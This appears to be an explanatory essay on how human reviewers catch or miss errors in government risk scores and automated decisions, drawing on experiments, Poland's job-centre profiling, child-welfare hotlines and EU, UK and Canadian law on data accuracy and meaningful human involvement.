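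Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice (h) and 28% of the correct advice (f). In every 1,000 trials, they corrected 97 of the AI's 250 errors and added 208 of their own, leaving 361 errors. They would have made fewer errors by always following the AI. To match the AI's accuracy while overriding that much correct advice, they would have had to correct 83% of its errors.

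Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details, or a written explanation, or both. Correct decisions rose from 62% with the overall advice alone to 67% with everything. Participants who saw everything agreed with the AI more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 77% of its correct advice, compared with 68% for those who saw only the overall advice, and overrode 35% of its wrong advice, compared with 44%. Agreeing more often led to more correct decisions because the AI was more accurate than the participants. If it had been less accurate, the same display would probably have made their decisions worse.

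Participants also trusted the advice too much when the separate assessments agreed. Showing them agreeing assessments reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%, even though the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Only eight of the listings with agreeing assessments had wrong advice, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues point out that both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A hotline worker might similarly put too much trust in two warnings about a father that both come from one false conviction record.

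Mishra and colleagues argue that information about how a system reached its advice is not evidence about the case. The participants could look at the car's photographs, but they had no mechanic to ask. They never learned whether their decisions were right, so they had no chance to improve. Caseworkers may have quite different rates, because the participants were not professionals and the AI's errors were errors of judgement rather than false inputs.

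People may like having a human involved even when it makes the results worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 students at a technical university in Zurich predicted how others had done in a maths test. Including a human in the process made the students more willing to use automated support but reduced accuracy. An agency therefore can't take the popularity of human oversight as a sign that it works.

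### Four conditions and a false conviction

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person needs four things to prevent harm from an automated system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To see what these require when the data are wrong, suppose a family's score is too high because the county has recorded another man's conviction as the father's.

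Causal power means that the worker can make a real difference. She lacks it if she can click "disagree" but an investigator goes out regardless. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, also says, of public benefits systems in the United States, that whoever oversees a system should have actual power to intervene. When the data contain a false conviction, the worker needs a way to get the record corrected as well as to change the decision. If she closes the call but nobody removes the conviction, her colleague will see the same inflated score next month. She doesn't have to edit the database herself. For a university admissions tool, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for staff to disregard the output and report the problem to the system's provider. On the hotline, that would work only if somebody acted on the report.

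Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The worker has to see the conviction and have something to compare it with, such as the date of birth on the court record, but she doesn't have to understand logistic regression. If a screen lists "criminal record" as the main reason for the score, she knows where to look but still has nothing to check the record against.

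Self-control is a worker's ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine it, as can work dull enough to make an ordinary person's mind wander. Mixed-up records are probably rare, so a worker might compare 200 dates of birth without finding a mismatch and stop paying attention before one appears.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to prevent harm and takes the interests of everyone involved into account. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to guard against unfairness while inviting only the best candidates. A hotline worker could face a similar conflict if her manager judged her by the number of calls she handled, because spending twenty minutes on a date of birth would help the family but hurt her record.

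Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. The conditions still help locate where corrections fail. Suppose a worker notices 70% of wrong scores, has time to investigate 80% of those, and gets her supervisor's approval for 70% of the overrides she proposes. She corrects 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 39% of wrong scores, about the same as the official with ordinary data in the table. Training that raised the share she notices to 90% would bring this to 50%, while a supervisor who approved every justified override would bring it to 56%. Neither change alone would be enough if she continued to override 10% of the sound scores.

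On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for preventing the harm. A worker who could not have known that the conviction belonged to someone else is therefore not responsible for missing the error, even if her name is on the decision.

It isn't always obvious which condition failed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses Robodebt as an example of unfitting intentions because staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the debts, but management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Such targets may explain why many employees passed debts without a proper review, but not the experience of Luke Baker, the reviewer who raised concerns. He had fitting intentions but lacked epistemic access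 and causal power.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Clerks in Poland's job centres could override an algorithm's decisions but rarely did. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the algorithm used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from a computer-based interview. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Early statistics indicate that clerks refused the algorithm's result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

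This figure limits the share of errors that clerks could have corrected by overriding the profile. If the profile was wrong for 10% of people, they corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override was justified. If it was wrong for 30%, they corrected at most a thirtieth.

Errors may well have been common. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology. They also found that the designers had fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. The interview may have added to the errors. Clerks asked people for their main obstacle to returning to work and had to match the answer to one of 22 options. If a man could not work because his mother was ill and the last bus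 left at five, the clerk would have had to record only one of those reasons.

The clerks' acceptance of the profiles did not reflect much confidence in them. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used mixed methods to examine what shaped the clerks' oversight. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems and neglected the setting in which they work. It identifies four types of factor, concerning policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and other accounts of the same system give examples of each.

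The policy was contradictory because the profile was supposed to be advice, but the labour ministry also wanted offices to standardise their decisions, and every override made them less standard. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, also discusses electronic surveillance as a policy factor. Clerks who thought someone was watching their overrides had another reason to avoid them.

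Organisation mattered because clerks had little time and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. As for professionalism, clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override. A clerk might know that a client's answers were out of date but not whether that was a good enough reason to override.

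The system also hindered checking by presenting its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they suited the person being profiled. The government kept the scoring rules secret, and Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the questions and rules only after disputes with the ministry, one of which went to court. An earlier article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argues that officials justified the secrecy by presenting profiling as technical and scientific.

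In a summary of a talk on the study, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Human in the loop* describes staff as relying too much on the computer's advice. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it, so the low override rate does not prove that they always deferred to the computer. For example, a clerk who thought that a woman belonged in the second profile might have picked a different obstacle from the list to get her there. The woman would get the help she needed, but her file would contain a false reason, and the ministry would record that the clerk had accepted the computer's profile. Managers who discourage overrides may therefore make the data less accurate and lose evidence of the errors.

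Poland's government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after criticism from auditors and a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

### Time for the right cases

Reviewers need time to find false entries, but agencies often adopt automated advice to save time. Barot, who reviewed the research for France's data protection authority, reports that people given very little time tend to follow the algorithm closely. The European Data Protection Supervisor therefore recommends giving reviewers enough time, and more time for decisions that need judgement.

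Few agencies could thoroughly check every case, so their choice of cases matters. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases have incomplete records, and that 60 of the 100 wrong pieces of advice are in these cases. The advice is then wrong in 30% of the cases with incomplete records but only 5% of the rest. An official who overrides 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice corrects 24 errors and adds 14 among the incomplete cases. Among the other 800, she corrects 16 and adds 76. If she checked only the 200 incomplete cases against the original records, at the higher rates from the table, and accepted the advice in the rest, 62 errors would remain. Checking all 1,000 cases that way would take five times the work and leave 57 errors.

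No agency should forbid overrides in the other 800, because a caller may report a fresh burn on a child whose file is complete. An agency could still direct extra checking to the files with gaps, but finding them is difficult. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, since it may be unable to recognise them. A file full of false zeros would probably end up among the 800.

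### Authority and second opinions

Officials also have to be able to act on what they find. Barot notes that when people attribute responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, departing from it can seem personally risky. The EDPS says that staff should not have to fear explicit or implied consequences for overriding the algorithm. It also warns against blaming them for failures that began with poor training, bad procedures or too many alerts.

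If officials lose that fear but don't get better information, they might also override more of the right advice. One safeguard is to have a second person review the decision, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The second person can either check the first official's decision or judge the case without knowing what the first official decided.

Whether a second official helps depends on whether either can override the advice alone or both must agree. Suppose two officials judge each case separately, and each overrides 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If either can override alone, they catch 64% of the errors but also reject 19% of the right advice. In 1,000 cases where 10% of the advice is wrong, they end up with 207 errors, compared with 150 for one official. If both must agree, they catch only 16% of the errors but reject just 1% of the right advice. They then end up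 with 93 errors, slightly fewer than the 100 that would result from always following the advice.

These figures assume that the two officials make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same false record of a conviction, they will probably miss the same error, and paying a second official will add very little protection. It would be better for one of them to consult the court record.

### Information that doesn't come from the system

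The EDPS also argues that explanations do not always improve oversight. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. The clinicians chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Barot adds that, overall, clinicians with recommendations did about as well as those without, and that both groups did worse than the system alone.

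In another study that Barot describes, the quality of doctors' diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice they got, regardless of whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. She suggests that this may be because the doctors had not formed their own view first. She considers two arrangements especially promising. In one, the official reaches a judgement before seeing the system's suggestion. In the other, the official and the system decide independently, and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the system.

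It takes little effort for officials to make their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice, but people who have already decided may look for reasons to reject the advice, as in Douglas County. Barot expects this arrangement to help most when the official is still unsure.

The official's judgement must also rest on different data from the algorithm's. Suppose a family's database summary wrongly lists a conviction for the father. If a hotline worker reads it, decides that he is dangerous and then sees a high score, the same error has influenced both her judgement and the score. She would learn more by asking the caller how old the father is, or by ringing the court, before she looked at the score.

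### Feedback on errors

Training can supply some of the feedback that hotline workers mostly lack. The EDPS recommends including examples of system failures in training, since research found that experiencing failures can reduce automation bias. Barot describes a training method that shows people selected cases in which an AI system is right, wrong, or wrong despite high confidence. People trained this way were better at deciding when to leave a question to the system. They were answering questions about passages of text, so a county would have to test whether the method also works for risk scores.

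To keep operators alert after training, airport screening software sometimes inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and immediately shows the operator whether she caught it. A county could similarly mix invented calls into training shifts, some with false zeros or a stranger's conviction in the file. Because the county would know which scores were wrong, it could calculate both h and f for its staff. It would also need to include equally realistic calls with accurate files, or workers might learn to distrust everything.

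Real cases need checking too, because the rate at which officials follow recommendations does not show whether they catch errors. The EDPS reports that an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, officers who overrode every wrong one and no others would produce that rate, but so would officers who overrode one in twenty at random. To tell the difference, auditors would have to investigate some cases where officers followed the recommendation and some where they overrode it, and compare the recommendations with corrected records.

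A sample like this finds errors only after the decision, and the EDPS points out that people whose cases fall outside the sample may get no remedy. If auditors discover that one court's records often lack dates of birth, the county can search for every family whose score used those records, including those outside the sample, then correct the entries and recalculate the scores. It should then measure its staff's overrides again. If the corrections cut the share of wrong advice from 10% to 5%, following the advice every time would leave 50 errors in 1,000 cases, but officials who still overrode 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice would leave 125.

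## What the law requires of the data and of the human decision-maker

European, British and Canadian rules cover the data, the information supplied with a system, the person who decides, and the reasons given to the affected person. These duties fall on different people, so an error can get past all of them without anyone clearly breaking a rule. The rules mostly leave agencies to choose whether to measure how many errors their staff catch.

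Suppose a woman applies in June for help with her rent. An employment database still lists a job she lost in March, so a model scores her claim as probably ineligible. A caseworker opens the file, sees the job and signs a refusal.

### Duties about the data

The broadest European duty is the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The principle requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Here the controller is the benefits agency, not the caseworker. An agency with a sensible routine for updating its files could argue that it took reasonable steps, even though this entry was wrong.

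Accuracy also depends on what the data are for. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice explained that a candidate's wrong answers do not make the data inaccurate, because an exam script exists to record what the candidate knew at the time. An employment office could similarly say that its entry correctly records a job held until March. The claimant's better argument is against the benefits agency, which used the entry to decide whether she had a job in June.

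She can have the entry corrected under Article 16. The controller must then tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old entry, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. She can also make the controller restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed entry. But she has to know that the entry exists, and she may only find out from the refusal.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 gives police forces a more specific duty. They must, as far as possible, distinguish facts from personal assessments and, when they send data to another force, add information that helps the recipient judge how accurate, complete, reliable and up to date the data are. The second duty comes close to legally requiring data quality tags. It applies to what one force sends another in a particular case, so these tags could be more useful than the red light on a whole column in the flat-hunting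 experiments. The GDPR has no equivalent for benefits agencies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for the data used to build a model and the data about a case. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, migration, the courts and decisions on essential public benefits. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (as quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

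The rule for case data is weaker. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system) must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. The rule does not mention errors or the age of the data. It is also hard to see how one woman's employment record could be representative. Her lawyer could argue that a job that ended in March is not relevant in June, but the agency might reply that another public body controls the database.

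The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's harmful averaging either, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR would still have applied to the income data.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, deals with outdated case data more directly by requiring federal departments to check that the data a system uses are relevant, accurate and up to date. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. However, it is a government policy, not a statute, so breaking it does not automatically make a decision unlawful.

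### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems should have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
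| GDPR accuracy principle and limits on automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act duty to support staff in learning about AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act duties on data, instructions and human oversight, for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as benefits and policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems that public authorities already use by then and do not significantly redesign | By 2 August 2030 |

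A benefits agency that introduced a scoring system in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before these duties applied, as long as nobody changed its design significantly. If our caseworker signed the refusal today, the claimant could rely on the GDPR but not on the Act's rules about input data.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

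### Duties to inform the people who use a system

Officials can't judge a score's reliability if the developer has told their agency nothing about it. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers, who develop or sell high-risk systems, to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions will also have to specify the input data the system needs.

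Deployers must take appropriate measures to follow the provider's instructions, and this duty could matter more for the rent claim than the rule on representative data. If the instructions require employment records less than a month old, an agency that fed in older records could be in breach. But this depends on what the provider chooses to write. A claimant can't rely on a vague specification, while a very strict one shifts the blame to an agency that may be unable to meet it. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises technology companies' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

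The instructions go to the agency, which still has to train its caseworkers. Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Douglas County's teams showed that staff may not read training materials, so an agency might meet this duty without its caseworkers knowing which records a score uses.

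### Duties on the person who decides

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

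These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They require an agency to make oversight possible but set no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. An overseer should also be able to detect "anomalies", but a job that ended in March looks the same on screen as a current one. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, and even then allows exceptions in policing, migration and asylum.

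The GDPR focuses more on whether a human decides at all. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law with suitable safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, cites guidelines from EU regulators under which a decision falls outside this rule only if human involvement is "meaningful, rather than just a token" gesture.

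The Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have no remedy, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court did not specify how often an organisation must follow scores to meet this test. Poland's job centres, where clerks almost never overrode the algorithm, would probably have met it more easily than Allegheny's hotline.

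In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger data, the court had said more about what a human reviewer must do. EU countries compare passengers' details with databases and risk criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been matched wrongly. The court held that officials must review every match individually and that governments must give them clear and precise rules for the review. This comes close to requiring officials to check the data, but the court was interpreting a law on passenger records, so the judgment does not automatically apply to benefits.

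In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised that automatically selecting people for a closer check can be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which could matter for risk scores that trigger investigations. In 2025 it consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, covering the people involved, the technology and its design, the working process and the organisation's management. It warned that time pressure or a confusing screen can make a review meaningless. An agency could use the guidance to find out why caseworkers never override a score, but it would still have to decide which records caseworkers should verify.

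In Canada, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels, which determine how much human involvement is required. A system at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points where a human can intervene. The rent claimant would benefit only if the caseworker at one of those points could learn about the lost job.

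### The UK's new safeguards and the gap they leave

Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now generally make such decisions, even significant ones, if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health records.

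The safeguards in Article 22C require an organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Being able to say "I lost that job in March" would probably help the rent claimant more than any explanation of the model.

But she gets these safeguards only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22A requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and Article 22D lets the government define meaningful involvement for particular kinds of case. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, also suggests that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should be trained, have the authority to change the decision and take account of the data behind it. The reviewer should check every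 decision before it takes effect, rather than only making spot checks.

Suppose two caseworkers receive the same claim, and the data contain an outdated entry. One accepts the score without opening the file, so the decision is solely automated and the claimant gets all four safeguards. The other spends ten minutes on the file, considers the job and the score, and refuses the claim. She was more careful, but the outdated entry still misled her, and the claimant has lost the safeguards that could have exposed it.

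The claimant would still have other rights, such as access to her data and any appeal that benefits law provides. Fewer special protections also make sense when a person has really considered a case. The gap arises because the law treats human involvement as a sign that a decision needs less checking, but a person who reads a false record may have no better information than the model used.

### The Tameside duty of inquiry

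English public law can fill part of this gap because it applies whether a human or a computer supplied the advice. The main authority is a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensives.

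The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. For the rent claim, the right question is whether the woman has a job now, and the agency could learn from the database only that she had one in March.

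In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, Huq (2026) argues that this duty should also cover the AI system. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out should depend on the legislation and on how heavily it relies on the system. An agency that uses scores only to sort its mail would have less to investigate than one that uses them to refuse benefits.

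This argument is attractive where data are poor. A caseworker cannot discover from one file that employment entries are usually three months late, but her agency could compare a sample of entries with employers' records. The law firm Browne Jacobson likewise warns in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source, relevance and quality of its key inputs. The duty might even extend to data that nobody has collected. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines Tameside as one possible way to challenge public bodies over gaps in their information.

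Courts leave authorities a lot of room to decide how much information they need. Huq cites a 2014 judgment about the reburial of Richard III, in which the High Court said that it is primarily for authorities to decide what to investigate. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. However, the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

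Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because information about a system's reliability may become essential once an authority depends on the system. Judges could adopt Huq's approach more easily, since it requires no new standard. But the claimant would have to show that the missing information was essential, which is hard when the agency holds most of the evidence.

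Courts may require officials to inquire more thoroughly when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the home secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. However, that case concerned detention, and Huq's extension of the duty to the reliability of AI systems is a proposal rather than a ruling.

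Even if judges accepted it, the claimant might lose. Suppose the agency tested its data last year and found that 98% of employment entries were current. The agency could reasonably rely on the system, even though her entry was among the 2% that were out of date. Inquiry into a system protects people from generally unreliable data but is less useful against a rare error in one file.

### Reasons for the person affected

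A claimant can challenge an outdated entry only if she learns that the agency used it. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data on request and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the credit company had used the personal data to reach the result. The credit company might meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by supplying a complicated formula.

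That kind of explanation would suit the rent claimant well: "Without the job at the bakery, the system would have rated your claim as eligible." But if the caseworker was meaningfully involved in the decision, the case may fall outside Article 22, and the claimant may have no right to an explanation of the logic.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision may ask the deployer about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the agency to list the data. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions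 effectively. That would be difficult if an agency mentioned "employment status" but not the date of the entry.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was not postponed, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

Canada's directive is more specific about data. At the higher impact levels, and for many refusals at the second level, an explanation must cover the system's role, the client's data and their source, the criteria applied to the data, the system's output and the main factors behind the decision. The rent claimant would know from the source whom to contact about the old job. The highest administrative court in the Netherlands held in a 2017 nitrogen pollution case that authorities relying on a computer model must publish the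 choices, data and assumptions behind it without waiting for a request. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although fairness or a particular statute often requires them.

### Who had to check the job entry

The regimes would direct an investigator of the rent refusal to different facts:

| Regime | What the investigator would have to establish |
|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle, EU and UK | Whether the agency took every reasonable step to keep its employment data current |
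| GDPR Article 22, EU | Whether the caseworker really decided, or the agency drew so strongly on the score that the score was the decision |
| AI Act, once its duties apply | Whether the input data were relevant, so far as the agency controlled them, and whether the overseer had the competence, training, authority and support she needed |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22C | Whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful and, if not, whether the claimant received the four safeguards |
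| Tameside duty, England | Whether any reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to refuse |
| Canada's directive, if a federal department had decided | Whether the department had checked that its data were accurate and up to date, and whether the impact level required a human to decide |
| Dutch guidance | Whether the caseworker had the time, information and authority for a meaningful review |

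None of these clearly requires the caseworker to check, before she signs, that the woman still has the job. The accuracy principle and the Canadian directive come closest to requiring a check of the data, but they bind the organisation, not the caseworker. The British guidance expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data, and the caseworker did that when she read the entry. Under Tameside, her agency would have a weak defence if the claim form said that the woman was unemployed and nobody followed this up. Its defence would be much stronger if the form didn't ask about employment and nothing in the file looked wrong.

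General administrative law sometimes goes further. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts before it decides, and a claimant could argue that those facts include whether she has a job. The duty also falls on the authority, which has to decide how its staff will carry it out.

A refusal can also be unlawful even if nobody had a duty to check. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the English Court of Appeal held that a court can overturn a decision because of a mistake about an established fact, if the mistake mattered and the person affected was not responsible for it. A letter from the woman's former employer could prove the mistake, though she might have difficulty if she had failed to report losing her job. For many British benefits, she could instead go to a tribunal, which can decide the facts again. Either remedy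 would come after the refusal, and her rent would still be due while she waited.

Similar problems arise when AI writes the record. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the safeguards meant to stop inaccurate information from entering asylum decisions through two Home Office tools.

A rule could make someone responsible for checking doubtful entries without requiring officials to verify everything. For example, an agency could require a caseworker to confirm any entry more than three months old before refusing a claim, if changing that entry would change the result. If 200 of 1,000 refusals depended on such an entry and each took a five-minute phone call to confirm, the agency would need about 17 hours of staff time. The caseworker would also know which fact she was responsible for. The rule would miss our claimant if someone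 had copied the old job into a new entry last week, so the agency would have to record when someone last confirmed the fact, as well as when it was entered.

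## Whether human oversight can justify using a fallible algorithm

Lawmakers often let an agency use an algorithm they don't fully trust, as long as a person makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that this condition gives the public little protection and gives the agency an excuse when something goes wrong.

### Green's argument

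Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone sign whatever the computer recommends. Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the advice. Allegheny County's documents are among these, and the county defended its tool partly by citing workers' willingness to use their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

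Discretion and meaningful input protect people only if officials can tell good advice from bad. Green reads the research as showing that they mostly can't. In experiments, people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. He also gives a reason to expect this, taken from Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

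If officials can't correct an algorithm's errors, promising human oversight makes a poor tool look acceptable without improving it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors in the score, so it required warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may only support sentences judges would have given anyway, there is no reason to use it, and if it changes sentences, the court's worries about errors remain.

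The promise of human oversight also shifts blame from those who adopt an algorithm to those who operate it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. He thinks leaders would escape blame this way even if oversight worked.

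### Justifying a tool before using it

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. He would ban some uses however accurate they are, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous tests and on whether outsiders can inspect it:

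| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. It could start with quick experiments on ordinary people, repeat them with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. None of the policies Green reviewed required testing people and the algorithm together before launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council discusses it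 at a public meeting and approves it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand. They use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a "human in the loop" without evidence that the person affects the decisions.

Green's proposal needs adapting to deal with bad data. His table rates a whole algorithm, but data quality varies between cases. A county could therefore apply the table separately to different groups of families and withhold the score for groups with sparse records. Tests before launch can miss faults that begin later, as Allegheny's false zeros did, so the monitoring after launch is essential.

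### Three replies, tested on false records

One reply to Green is that staff with their own information do correct some errors, as Allegheny's workers did. Green mentions the Allegheny study briefly, but contrasts it with another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

The appeal to human oversight is stronger when the data are at fault than when the model is. Bainbridge's problem is that the reviewer has to judge a better forecaster than herself. But a worker who sees three earlier reports in a family's file, when the model's input recorded none, doesn't have to be good at forecasting, because she has information the model lacked. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came where the AI was better than the people, and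 there were gains where it wasn't. False inputs can make a good model less accurate than the worker in the cases where they occur, so her review may help most there.

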